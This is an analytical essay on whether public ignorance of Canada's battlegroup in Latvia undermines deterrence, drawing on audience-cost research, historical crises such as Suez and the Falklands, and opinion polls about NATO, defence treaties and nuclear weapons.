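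Party loyalty seems to affect audience costs less than one might expect. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) reports an experiment run during the transition after the 2016 American election. Respondents read about a broken threat by Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. Both he and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him. If it works for a president whom half the respondents distrust, it would probably work for most leaders.

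The basic finding also holds outside the United States. In the preregistered study *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon, Weeks and Weiss repeated the audience-cost experiment and three other well-known studies in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The results held up well across the seven countries.

All these experiments tell respondents directly about the broken threat. Outside a survey, citizens have to learn about it from the press or the political opposition. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the press must be free for the mechanism to work. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, includes both the press and the opposition in his model. The experiments are good evidence that people dislike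 empty threats when someone points them out. They are weaker evidence of how many votes a leader would lose, and they do not measure what an adversary expects.

### The historical case against audience costs

If audience costs matter as much as Fearon supposed, historians should find evidence of them in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and closely studied the ones that seemed most favourable to the theory. They found hardly any evidence that audience costs mattered.

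The Suez crisis of 1956 was their clearest case. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back and let their troops occupy positions along the canal. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. They had clearly retreated from an explicit ultimatum, but neither leader suffered much for it. In Britain, 53 per cent said after the ceasefire that they agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. He resigned two months later because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The approval rating of the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent the following March.

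The British public had disliked the threat from the beginning. In September, 49 per cent disapproved of giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, and 34 per cent approved. Eden's critics attacked him for poor judgement and for lying to Parliament about his collusion with Israel, whose invasion of Egypt had supplied the pretext for intervening, but hardly any complained that he had failed to carry out his threat. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters care more about the policy than about whether a leader's words and actions match.

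President Carter did suffer politically after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in 1979, but the order of events does not fit the theory. At first, 70 per cent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial, and Carter's approval rating rose from 32 to 61 per cent. By January 1980, 58 per cent thought he should have taken stronger action. He threatened military force only in April, partly in response to that pressure. Voters later punished him for what they saw as a weak policy, and they would probably have done so even if he had never made the threat.

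Snyder and Borghard found more support for Fearon in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had warned publicly in September 1962 that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. In October he told his advisers that he regretted the warning, because doing nothing after it would increase the risks. He and his brother agreed that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. But Americans had wanted a tougher policy on Cuba before the warning, and he had gone public partly to satisfy them. The warning was also vague. McNamara pointed out that the government had promised only to act, which left room for a blockade instead of an invasion.

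Such vagueness is normal. In a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises that Snyder and Borghard draw on, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threats that created a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified grave consequences. When they did issue a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. A vague threat gives the public little to hold a leader to, so it adds little to the penalty for retreat.

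The adversaries in these crises paid surprisingly little attention to audience costs. Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser cancelled his plans to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war after watching films of an anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Nasser was following British politics closely, and what he saw made the threat less credible to him. Khrushchev's foreign minister warned him that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States, but he went ahead anyway. In 1959 Mao apparently took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that the Indian government was supporting Tibetan rebels. The second premise is partly a claim about how the adversary reasons, so these examples weaken it even if leaders did face political consequences at home.

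The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that the mechanism had been crucial in any of them. In his account, governments considered each other's domestic politics mainly to judge what the other country wanted and whether its people would support a war. They rarely considered whether a particular statement had left a leader unable to back down.

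### Why the costs are hard to observe

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, had explained in 2001 why a search of this kind might fail even if Fearon was right. Suppose a leader who abandons a threat suffers a political penalty of 2 in one democracy and 50 in another. Leaders in the first country bluff often and sometimes get caught, so the historical record shows many empty threats with little punishment. Leaders in the second make threats only when they intend to carry them out, and adversaries usually give way. The penalty of 50 therefore never appears in the record, although fear of it makes the second country's threats credible.

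Snyder and Borghard accept part of this argument but think it goes too far. A public threat cannot demonstrate resolve if leaders run no risk of punishment, so the theory implies that some leaders should occasionally back down and be punished. Leaders do sometimes abandon a clear ultimatum, as at Suez, and historians can see what happens to them afterwards.

But the leaders who abandon threats are not a random sample. Eden's retreat was fairly safe because most of his voters had not wanted the ultimatum, and a prime minister with a more warlike public might have pressed on. The penalties historians observe are therefore probably lower than those that deterred other leaders from retreating. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* raises a similar problem over time. A country may accept a large penalty today only if it expects a lasting peace in return, and historians' data do not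 record that expected future. The paper addresses this by estimating audience costs from a dynamic model of escalation.

Statistical comparisons have not settled the question either. Some researchers have asked whether democracies win more of their confrontations, as Fearon's model predicts. But democracies might win because they choose weaker targets or, as Schultz argues, because an adversary can see that the opposition party supports the threat. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser also found that the standard datasets consist mostly of cases where nobody made a relevant threat.

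The selection problem means that the lack of clear cases cannot refute the theory, but the problem is not evidence for the theory either. Because the theory's main effects cannot be observed, it needs other support, and so far most of that comes from surveys about hypothetical presidents. In a review of Reiter's work on hand-tying, Gleditsch calls the absence of clear real examples a "red flag".

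The awareness argument can withstand some of this criticism because it does not depend on audience costs in Fearon's narrow sense. Its second premise requires only that voters would punish the leader for failing to defend Latvia. They might do so because he broke a promise or because they did not want Russia to take Latvia. The historical evidence counts mainly against the first kind of punishment and gives some support to the second, as Carter's experience suggests. But voters can be angry about the loss of Latvia without having heard that Canada promised to defend it. If the argument relies on the second kind of punishment, a poll showing that Canadians don't know about the battlegroup weakens the commitment much less.

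### Leaders who keep their hands untied

The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that leaders put themselves in this position. In *Untied Hands* (2025), he argues that governments would rather have a less credible threat than lose the freedom to stay out of a war they do not want. Fearon advised leaders to tie their hands, but Reiter thinks they are more likely to sink costs, because spending money in advance leaves them free to back down. He makes the same argument about small garrisons abroad.

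Reiter's evidence on alliances is the most relevant to Latvia. He writes that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member argue that it can stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Allowing for that language, he finds no clear violations in that period. Reiter's chapter *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances* shows how the United States used such clauses in NATO, in its alliance with Taiwan and in the Manila Pact, which covered parts of Asia. Four presidents relied on the Manila Pact's flexibility to keep out of conflicts involving Laos, Pakistan or South Vietnam.

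President Johnson was the exception. He knew that the Manila Pact gave him a way to avoid the war in Vietnam but felt unable to use it, even though he used the same flexibility to stay out of the war between India and Pakistan in 1965. His case suggests that a leader can feel bound by a commitment that does not legally bind him, but in many other cases presidents did not feel bound.

Reiter allows that hand-tying may sometimes happen, but he thinks governments generally avoid it, largely because some forms of it would work and could drag them into a disastrous war. His findings are therefore compatible with leaders suffering politically when they break promises. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, who also studied treaties, see the same caution as a sign that leaders do. In *Careful Commitments*, they examined alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that those among democracies are more likely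 to oblige members to consult one another than to commit them in advance to fight. They argue that democratic leaders promise less because they expect serious consequences for breaking their word.

A treaty loophole may also protect a leader less at home than abroad. If Latvia were attacked, Canada could send fuel and medical supplies and argue that it had met its Article 5 obligations, but voters who thought the clause was a promise to fight might not be satisfied. Reiter's evidence about treaty texts is strong on what governments can legally do, but weaker on what they could survive politically.

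This work matters for the awareness argument mainly because adversaries can also see the loopholes in a commitment. If Moscow knows that Ottawa has deliberately left itself a way out, it has less reason to treat Canadian voters' anger as decisive, even if every voter knows about the battlegroup.

### Interests and military power

The main rival explanation of credibility gives voters little role. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the military power to carry it out without unacceptable losses, and enough at stake to make doing so worthwhile. He tested this "current calculus" theory against the view that leaders judge a threat by the country's record of keeping its word.

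Press examined how German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British leaders assessed the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. From 1958 Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and let the deadlines pass. Western leaders continued to take his threats seriously, which would be surprising if broken threats destroyed credibility. Press attributes the threats' continued credibility to the growth of Soviet nuclear power.

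Press's cases tested reputation, so they do not directly measure audience costs, and Khrushchev had no electorate to fear. A leader's need for votes could also count as one of the leader's interests. But Press's evidence comes from what decision-makers said to each other while judging an opponent, which is close to the subject of the second premise. It agrees with Trachtenberg's evidence and with Snyder and Borghard's. Governments facing a threat talk a great deal about forces and stakes, and much less about the political damage the other side's leader would suffer by backing down.

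The two explanations work together, because a political penalty at home can decide whether a leader fights only when interests and military power have already brought him close to fighting. If the losses from fighting exceed the gains by 20, a political penalty of 25 for not fighting is enough to make him fight. If a stronger garrison or a more valuable ally reduces that difference to 10, a penalty of 12 is enough. If the war might turn nuclear and the difference is 500, even being voted out of office might not make him prefer to fight.

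Canada's case probably depends more on power and interests than on punishment by voters at home. The prime minister would have to weigh the grave danger of war with a nuclear power against the risk that, if Canada stayed out, it could no longer rely on NATO for its own defence. That risk would be serious even if no voter blamed him. Canada would also not fight alone, so Russian planners would have to consider what the United States, Germany and Poland would do. They would therefore learn more about the chance of a fight from the size of the allied forces and what the allies stand to lose than from a poll of what Canadians know.

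## What surveys show the public knows about deployments, treaties and weapons

The third premise of the awareness argument, that most of the public does not know of the commitment, should be the easiest to check, but nobody seems to have published a poll asking Canadians whether they know about the battlegroup in Latvia. Related surveys suggest that most people know little about particular deployments, though about half can say what NATO is for. Many people also believe in treaties and weapons that do not exist.

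### Troops abroad

Canada's Department of National Defence has surveyed opinion on the country's armed forces since the late 1990s. In 2018, a year after Canadian troops arrived in Latvia, the polling firm Leger questioned more than 1,500 adults for the department. Radio Canada International reported that 26 per cent had some awareness of what the forces had been doing. At the time, 540 members of the forces were in Latvia. Later surveys asked whether people had recently read, seen or heard anything about the forces. The department's *Views of the Canadian Armed Forces* (2024) reports that 28 per cent had in 2020 and 34 per cent in 2023. The 2025 edition gives 42 per cent for 2021 and 35 per cent for August 2024, when 2,317 adults took part.

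These figures are a poor guide to what Canadians know about the battlegroup in Latvia. Someone who answers yes may have read only about allegations of misconduct in the forces, one of the few stories that the department's focus groups could remember. People who have known about the battlegroup for years may answer no because they have seen no recent news of it. The summary results on international roles for 2023 and 2024 include no figure for Latvia.

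In January 2024 the department's contractor held ten focus groups with 67 people. Apart from some references to Ukraine, participants could not say where Canadian forces were operating abroad. But this tested recall, and recalling an answer from memory is harder than recognising it in a list. The difference showed when the same groups discussed the forces' work at home. Without help, they talked almost entirely about natural disasters. When moderators showed them a list that included search and rescue and Arctic patrols, many said they took most of these roles for granted. Some of those who could not name Latvia might likewise have recognised it in a list.

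Germany plans to station a brigade of about 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilian staff in Lithuania, according to a Bundestag document. marineforum's *New population survey* reports that the German armed forces' social research centre surveyed over 2,000 randomly selected people between 11 April and 17 May 2025. It asked whether they knew very much, rather a lot, rather little or nothing about each of twelve missions abroad, including the one in Lithuania. ZMSBw (2025) reports that roughly a fifth claimed to know very much or rather a lot about the Lithuania mission, and roughly a third said they knew nothing about it. Claimed knowledge was not much higher for any other mission. The share of Germans who feel badly informed about missions abroad rose from 27 per cent in 2015 to 53 per cent in 2025.

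Respondents rated their own knowledge, and some people are more modest than others. The question also stated that the mission existed and was meant to deter a threat to NATO territory and, if necessary, defend Lithuania. Someone who had heard of the brigade but knew nothing more might have answered "nothing" or "rather little", so the survey does not show how many Germans were unaware of it.

Of the Germans who said they knew more about the mission in Lithuania, 76 per cent approved of it, compared with 38 per cent of those who said they knew less. ZMSBw concludes that knowledge strongly influences support. That may be true, but people who already favour a mission probably follow news about it more closely, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

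Britain has led NATO's battlegroup in Estonia since 2017. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *United Kingdom to Increase Military Presence in Estonia* (2026) reports that a unit of about 1,200 British troops is expected there in 2027. No published poll seems to show how many Britons know about the deployment.

The clearest evidence of public ignorance about a deployment comes from the United States. In January 2024 about 900 American troops were in Syria, and Iranian-backed militias had attacked US forces there and in Iraq more than 150 times in a few months. YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults between 8 and 15 January for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the troops withdrawn, and asked "in which of the following countries does the U.S. currently have troops stationed?" Defense Priorities' *Poll* (2024) reports that fewer than 30 per cent knew about the troops in Syria, and fewer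 than a quarter knew that militias had attacked them in the past month.

YouGov weighted the sample in the usual way and the wording was neutral, so the sponsor's views are no reason to reject these two figures. Respondents chose from a list, so difficulty recalling a name cannot explain the low figures. Some may have known that American troops were under fire in the Middle East but not in which country.

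In the same poll, opposition to the mission grew as the number of hypothetical American deaths rose. This result should be treated with more caution. The pollsters first told respondents that no US service members had been killed during the mission, although a bombing in Manbij had killed two in January 2019. They then asked only whether respondents would support continuing the mission, so anyone who wanted to retaliate and then leave could not say so. Since the 2010s, researchers have tested reactions to attacks on troops in proper experiments, which are better evidence of what voters would demand.

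### What people know about NATO

Americans know more about NATO than about the troops in Syria. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,507 American adults between 23 and 29 March 2026, in a year when the alliance was often in the news. *How much do you know about NATO?* (Lesage and Fagan, 2026) reports that 55 per cent identified promoting its members' security as a central focus of NATO, and 57 per cent knew that its members are concentrated in Europe and North America. Asked which of Estonia, Turkey, Bulgaria and Ukraine was not a member, 45 per cent chose Ukraine and 45 per cent were not sure. Only 34 per cent knew that the European allies had increased their defence spending. On the fifth question, 63 per cent knew that Greenland is Danish territory.

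Pew had also asked three of these questions in 2024, and the share of correct answers to each had since risen by at most four percentage points. None of the five questions covered Article 5, which sets out what NATO's members have promised to do if one of them is attacked.

Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Suppose that everyone who does not know an answer either chooses "not sure" or picks one of the k options at random. Each wrong option then attracts as many guessers as the right one does. If C per cent answer correctly and W per cent answer wrongly, the share who really know is

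C − W/(k − 1).

The question about NATO's central focus had four options, and 55 per cent of respondents answered correctly while 18 per cent answered incorrectly. After correcting for guessing, we can estimate that about 49 per cent knew the answer (55 − 18/3). The question about European defence spending had three options, and 21 per cent answered incorrectly, so the same correction lowers the estimate from 34 per cent to 23.5 per cent (34 − 21/2).

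This correction is only approximate, because people do not guess at random. On one question, 12 per cent chose promoting trade, while 3 per cent each chose prosecuting international crimes and reducing the effects of climate change. People also differ in how willing they are to guess. Men answered an average of 3.1 of Pew's five questions correctly and women 2.0, and Lesage and Fagan suggest that men's greater readiness to guess may explain some of the gap.

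The British results are similar. In November 2019 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, and the YouGov-Cambridge Centre surveyed two samples of just over 1,600 British adults. One sample chose from a list the statement they thought best described NATO's core purpose. According to RUSI's *The British Public Still Believes in NATO*, 45 per cent chose "to safeguard the security of Western countries". A quarter chose "don't know" or "none of these", and 15 per cent chose a statement the researchers had made up, that NATO provided the military force of the United Nations.

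Far more people valued NATO than could identify its purpose. In the other sample, 79 per cent said belonging to it was important to British interests. As a check, the researchers also asked about the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which oversees the metric system, and 42 per cent said belonging to that was important too. Some people evidently approve of any international body that sounds official, but NATO scored 37 points higher, so many of its supporters must have had at least a vague idea of why it mattered.

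### Treaties that do not exist

According to two figures that have circulated for years, only 4.8 per cent of Americans knew that the United States had a treaty obligation to help defend Latvia, while 55.3 per cent wrongly believed that it had one to defend Israel. The American Conservative's *American Views of Allies and Threats* repeated both figures without naming the pollster or giving a date.

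These figures come from a survey of 1,000 American adults that Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, designed and YouGov ran between 26 April and 2 May 2012. Respondents saw a list of thirteen countries and ticked all those with which they thought the United States had "a formal treaty that pledges the United States to help defend that country". The survey took place two years before Russia seized Crimea and five years before NATO sent battlegroups to the Baltic states, so the figure for Latvia may well be higher now. *Poll responses by party ID* (Valentino, 2017) gives the full results.

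| Countries with a US defence treaty | Ticked by | Countries without one | Ticked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 46.7% | Israel | 55.3% |
| Japan | 42.4% | Kuwait | 27.7% |
| Germany | 36.6% | Taiwan | 23.4% |
| Turkey | 17.3% | Saudi Arabia | 21.3% |
| Romania | 7.5% | Mexico | 20.7% |
| Latvia | 4.8% | India | 11.8% |
| | | Egypt | 10.4% |

Across the whole list, an average of 25.9 per cent of respondents ticked each treaty ally and 24.4 per cent ticked each country without a treaty, so respondents could hardly tell the two groups apart. The list was difficult because it put little-known allies beside countries that politicians and journalists often call allies. Respondents seem to have ticked countries that they associated with American troops or friendship.

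The same treaty covers Germany and Latvia, but the share of respondents who ticked Germany was almost 32 points higher. The question did not mention NATO, so to tick Latvia a respondent had to know that NATO's members promise to help one another, know that Latvia was a member, and connect the two facts. The 4.8 per cent figure for Latvia therefore reflects how little Americans thought about Latvia more than how many of them knew of the NATO promise.

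Lists of this kind also make it hard to distinguish ignorance from error. A person who left Latvia blank may have believed there was no treaty, had no idea, or skimmed the list and ticked the first few familiar names. YouGov did not let people answer "don't know" for individual countries, and some of the 21.6 per cent who ticked "none of the above countries" probably did so because they didn't know. The share was 41.3 per cent among people who were unsure of their party or supported a minor one, and this group also chose "don't know" unusually often elsewhere in the survey.

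The false belief that the United States has a defence treaty with Israel matters to the awareness argument as much as the ignorance about Latvia. If voters punish leaders for breaking promises, they will punish them for breaking the promises they think exist. A president who stayed out of a war that threatened Israel might face anger for breaking a nonexistent treaty. The respondents may still have been right about American policy, because presidents of both parties have repeatedly promised to support Israel's security.

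An adversary who judged commitments by public awareness would wrongly conclude from Valentino's figures that the United States was more firmly committed to Mexico than to Turkey, which had been in NATO since 1952 and had American nuclear weapons on its soil.

### Missile defence and nuclear weapons

Many Americans have also believed that their country had a weapon it did not have. In July 2000 CBS News and the *New York Times* found that 58 per cent of the public thought the United States already had a missile defence system. Another 14 per cent were unsure, and 28 per cent correctly said that it had none. *Public Supports Concept of Missile Defense*, a 2001 Gallup article by Moore, cites this result. Gallup's own polls at the time mostly asked whether the country should build such a system. In another July 2000 poll, only 11 per cent told Gallup that they were following the issue very closely.

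A poll in about November 2017 produced almost the same figure. McLaughlin & Associates, a firm that polls for Republicans, asked American voters whether the country had a system that could shoot down a nuclear missile from North Korea or Iran. Fifty-seven per cent said yes, 16 per cent said no and 27 per cent were unsure. The firm's *Most Incorrectly Say US Can Reliably Shoot Down Nukes, Polls Show* (2018), which gives no sample size, treats the majority as mistaken and uses the result to argue for more missile defence.

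But the question asked whether the system could shoot down a single missile, not whether it could do so reliably. By 2017 the United States had interceptors in Alaska and California, which had failed about half the time in tests, so a voter who said that the system could shoot down one missile was not clearly wrong. The pollsters calculated that, at even odds and with one interceptor for each missile, the chance of stopping five missiles was 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. With two interceptors for each missile, and if each shot succeeds or fails independently, the chance is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The right answer depends on the size of the attack and the number of interceptors.

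The two polls used different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, about the same share of Americans believed the country had a missile defence when it had none as when it had a limited one. They probably assumed that a country with such powerful armed forces must be able to defend itself. Believing in a missile defence could itself affect deterrence, because voters who think they are protected may be more willing to support a confrontation with a nuclear power.

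People are also more likely to admit uncertainty when pollsters invite them to. In February 2001 Gallup asked Americans about missile defence and offered "unsure" as an answer, which 36 per cent chose. In July 2000, when Gallup and its media partners asked whether the government should spend the money to build a system, without offering that option, only 11 per cent said they had no opinion. The wording differed in other ways, and both questions asked for opinions rather than facts. But when a factual question does not offer "don't know", fewer people will probably admit they are unsure, which makes uninformed people look misinformed.

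Europeans know little about the nuclear weapons in their own countries. The Conversation (2019) reported on a June 2018 survey of 7,000 people aged 18 to 50 in nine countries. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American ones, and Poland and Sweden have none. When asked how many nuclear weapons there were in their country, 65.6 per cent of respondents said they did not know. Even in Britain and France, where the figures are public, only 2.9 and 1.7 per cent respectively came close to the right number.

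However, a question about the number of weapons is a harsh test. A Briton may know that the navy's submarines carry nuclear missiles but not how many warheads there are, and the number matters little to whether he would expect Britain to retaliate. In the host countries, governments do not normally confirm that the American weapons are there, so official secrecy causes some of the ignorance.

The same survey asked which countries have nuclear weapons. Both the United States and Russia appeared in 69 per cent of answers, but 44.5 per cent wrongly included Iran, and only 3.6 per cent picked all nine nuclear states and no others. Some people will tick a wrong answer on almost any list. When asked about the effects of a nuclear explosion, 21 per cent ticked hurricanes and 33 per cent ticked erosion. Iran's figure is higher than either, which the researchers plausibly attribute to years of news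 coverage that presented an Iranian bomb as imminent.

An earlier European survey reached a more reassuring conclusion, largely because it asked about a different topic. *The Next Generation(s) of Europeans Facing Nuclear Weapons* (Pelopidas, 2017), available from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, used a poll of 10,455 EU citizens aged 14 to 30, who answered through websites and mobile apps in July and August 2015. Pelopidas found no worrying lack of knowledge of nuclear danger. For example, only 17.6 per cent thought that an accidental launch had been possible in the past but no longer was. The largest gap was that 38.8 per cent knew of no close calls since the Cold War.

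Some of these questions tested opinions as much as knowledge. In the survey, 32.2 per cent of people denied that possessing nuclear weapons makes a country vulnerable, and Pelopidas counted them as lacking knowledge. Many supporters of nuclear deterrence would defend that answer, since they think the weapons prevent attacks. The survey also did not ask which countries have nuclear weapons or what would lead those countries to use them, so it does little to test the third premise.

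However, Pelopidas describes a French version of the awareness argument. Some French strategists hold that a president's nuclear threats are credible only if the nation supports him. If they are right, informed citizens could weaken deterrence as easily as uninformed ones. In France, 51.2 per cent of respondents, who must have known that nuclear weapons existed, said that these weapons did not make them feel safe.

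### Knowing of a deployment and wanting to defend an ally

People can support defending an ally without knowing much about the troops already there. In the German survey, 75 per cent said the armed forces should help an ally that is attacked, although only about a fifth claimed to know much about the mission in Lithuania. In Canada in August 2024, 76 per cent agreed that membership of organisations such as NATO was important for Canadian security, and 63 per cent backed combat support missions for NATO and the United Nations.

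Valentino's survey shows the same pattern in the United States. If Russia invaded Poland, 36 per cent would approve of sending American ground forces to protect it, 25 per cent would disapprove, and the rest had no view either way. Dartmouth's *Unipolar Disorder (Foreign Policy)* (2012) quotes Valentino as saying that Americans showed "little willingness to reconsider any of our major overseas commitments". They could not have described those commitments accurately. More than 60 per cent also agreed that the country could no longer afford to defend all its allies.

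Survey respondents risk nothing by saying that an ally deserves help. The German question did not mention Russia, casualties or nuclear weapons, and opinions based on little knowledge can change quickly. In May 2000, 58 per cent of Americans favoured continuing to try to build a missile defence. When CBS and the *New York Times* asked these supporters to suppose that many scientists thought it would never work, the share of the public still in favour fell to 25 per cent. Support for defending Latvia might similarly fall if voters heard what a war with Russia could involve, or rise if they saw Russian troops in Riga.

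Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on what counts as the commitment. Most Canadians probably do not know of the battlegroup in Latvia, although the evidence is indirect. The premise is much more doubtful if the commitment is NATO's promise that its members will defend one another. In the 2024 Canadian survey, 63 per cent rated themselves at least somewhat familiar with NATO, though the British and American results suggest that fewer could have explained its purpose.

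A better poll would begin by asking Canadians, without a list, where their troops are serving abroad. It would then show them a list that included Latvia and similar countries with no Canadian garrison, and let them answer "don't know" for each. If 40 per cent said there were troops in Latvia and 25 per cent said the same of a country that had none, the 15-point difference would be a better measure of knowledge than the 40 per cent. Finally, it would ask what Canada would do if Russia invaded Latvia, to learn whether people who know of the battlegroup also understand its purpose.

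## Whether the public must know before a commitment is broken

The fourth premise of the awareness argument is that a public that does not know of a commitment cannot punish its breach. This is true if it refers to what people know when they judge the leader, but the poll in the third premise measures what they know beforehand. If a prime minister abandoned Latvia, Canadians would judge that decision after days or months of news about the invasion. The argument therefore works only if people who do not know of the commitment now would still not know of it then.

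The Falklands invasion shows how quickly public attention can change. Most Britons had probably given the islands little thought before Argentina landed on Friday 2 April 1982. The House of Commons met the next day, its first Saturday sitting since Suez, and members of both main parties attacked the government. On Monday Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary. His critics blamed him for failing to prevent the invasion, not for breaking a promise to respond to it. But their reaction gave Thatcher a good idea of how they would treat a prime minister who let Argentina keep the islands.

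### How many people must know

In the earlier example, fighting would bring the leader a net loss of 20, so he fights only if backing down would bring him a larger loss at home. Suppose that the public would impose a penalty of 40 if everyone knew of the promise, and that the penalty is proportional to the share of people who know. If a share *a* knows at the time of the breach, the penalty is 40*a*, which exceeds 20 only if more than half the public knows by then.

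Suppose 30 per cent of the public know of the promise beforehand and 80 per cent know after a week of headlines. If awareness stayed at 30 per cent, the leader's penalty for backing down would be 12, and he would back down. After the headlines the penalty would be 32, so he would fight. A poll taken the month before would have found most people unaware of the promise and would have been a poor guide to what he would do. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured any of them for Latvia.

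The 50 per cent who learn late may add less than this to the price. The news might not reach them, or they might care less about a promise they have only just heard of. Let q be the chance that the news reaches them in time, and let d be their anger as a fraction of the anger of someone who knew all along. The expected price is then

40(0.3 + 0.5qd) = 12 + 20qd,

which exceeds 20 when qd > 0.4. If the news is certain to spread, latecomers need to be only a little over 40 per cent as angry as everyone else. If q and d are both 0.6, their product is 0.36, the price is 19.2, and the leader just prefers to back down.

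Real political penalties are not proportional in this way. A leader facing a close election might fear the anger of the 30 per cent alone, while one with a large majority and four years left might ignore the 80 per cent. But the example separates two questions that evidence can help to answer: whether anyone would tell the public, and whether people would care once told.

### Who tells the public

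The political scientist Matthew Baum, whom Slantchev quotes, wrote in 2004 that a leader suffers audience costs only if he backs down and the public knows about the threat. Slantchev replied that this knowledge is not enough, because voters must also have a reason to remove the leader. In Slantchev's model, they have one when they discover that the leader pursued a policy they would have rejected if they had known what he knew.

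In the model, the leader and the opposition both know whether a policy is good or bad, but voters see only an imperfect report in the media. In a democracy, where the leader cannot realistically silence the opposition, voters learn nothing from its verdict because it wants them to think every policy is bad. In a dictatorship that can easily silence critics, the opposition praises everything. Its statements are informative only under governments that could suppress some criticism but not all of it.

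Media reports are more useful to voters than politicians' statements because journalists are not seeking office. The more accurate the reports, the less often a leader persists with a policy he knows is bad. In Slantchev's worked example, where voters strongly favour the leader, he is certain to persist when reporting is poor, but a moderate improvement in accuracy cuts the chance to 25 per cent. Slantchev chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. He also gives a historical example of news arriving late. The Argentine junta controlled the press, but on 15 June 1982 newspapers reported that its garrison in the Falklands had surrendered. The public was furious, and Galtieri lost power within days.

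Potter and Baum (2014) give the opposition a larger role in *In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed*. They argue that opposition politicians expose a leader's mistakes and the media tell voters about them. They tested this on militarised disputes between 1965 and 1999 by examining how often the target responded with military action instead of conceding. They measured opposition by the number of parties in parliament and access to the media by the number of televisions per thousand people. When a country with many parties started a dispute, its target was less likely to respond with military action if the country had more televisions per person. Television made no such difference when the country had few parties.

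One would expect this pattern if adversaries take more notice of leaders whose voters will hear about a retreat, but the evidence is indirect. Countries with many televisions are also rich, which may make them more formidable, although that would not explain why the pattern appears only where there are many parties. The data also cover only how adversaries responded, not whether voters learned of a promise they had not known about.

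Slantchev's result conflicts with this less than it seems to, because a government can hide the quality of a policy much more easily than it can hide a published promise. An opposition leader who calls the government's policy foolish gives voters little information, since she would probably say so even if it were sound. But if she says that the prime minister promised to defend Latvia, reporters can check her claim against the text of the North Atlantic Treaty and footage of Canadian ministers visiting the troops.

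The opposition must also want to alert the public. In *Looking for Democratic Constraint*, the opening chapter of *War and Democratic Constraint*, Baum and Potter (2015) note that American news coverage of foreign affairs tends to follow the debate among politicians. If the parties agree, the coverage is supportive, and the public usually is too. Canada has a free press and several parties in its House of Commons, so news of its promise to Latvia would almost certainly spread after an open Russian invasion. However, if the government and the main opposition party both wanted to stay out of the war, the press might report much less about the promise.

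Even a well-informed public cannot always control its leader. In February 2003, 52 per cent of Britons opposed attacking Iraq and 29 per cent supported it, and London saw the largest demonstration in the country's history. Tony Blair still sent 45,000 troops. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, supported the war, so voters who opposed it had no obvious alternative government. Canada stayed out and cited public opposition as a main reason. Baum's *The Iraq Coalition of the Willing and (Politically) Able* compared more countries and found that coverage of Iraq was more critical where there were more parties. Where more people had access to the media, more of them opposed the war and their governments tended to send fewer troops.

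### Whether people who learn late care

Several survey experiments have told people about an alliance only after describing an attack or a crisis. Some respondents must have been hearing of the commitment for the first time, so the design imitates well a public that learns of a commitment late, although the researchers were not studying that question.

*Defense treaties increase domestic support for military action and casualty tolerance* (Justwan and Berejikian, 2022) reports Americans' views on a possible military crisis between North and South Korea. *Defense treaties affect support of military action* (Beeson, 2022), a summary from the researchers' university, describes two surveys of more than 1,500 people each. In the first, half the respondents learned that the United States had an alliance with South Korea. They were more willing than the others to use force to protect South Korea,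 and the effect was largest among political independents. In the second, the researchers cited the treaty's obligation to help. Support rose among Republicans, Democrats and independents, and respondents also accepted more deaths among American troops and Korean civilians. They thought the United States was morally bound to keep its word and that breaking it would damage the country's reputation.

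The effect also appears in other countries. In *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* (2023), Tomz, Weeks and Bansak described a Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden to 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries. They randomly varied whether the victim belonged to NATO at the time. In every country, voters were far more willing to defend the victim if it was a member. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* summarises a 2026 experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf about an attack on an unnamed country. An alliance increased support for intervention most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil.

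The historical cases could not show whether voters would care about the broken promise or only about the loss of Latvia. These experiments help separate the two. Respondents in the NATO experiment read about the same victim and attacker, and only the victim's NATO membership varied. Their answers are good evidence that people care about the promise itself, including those who learn of it only when the fighting starts.

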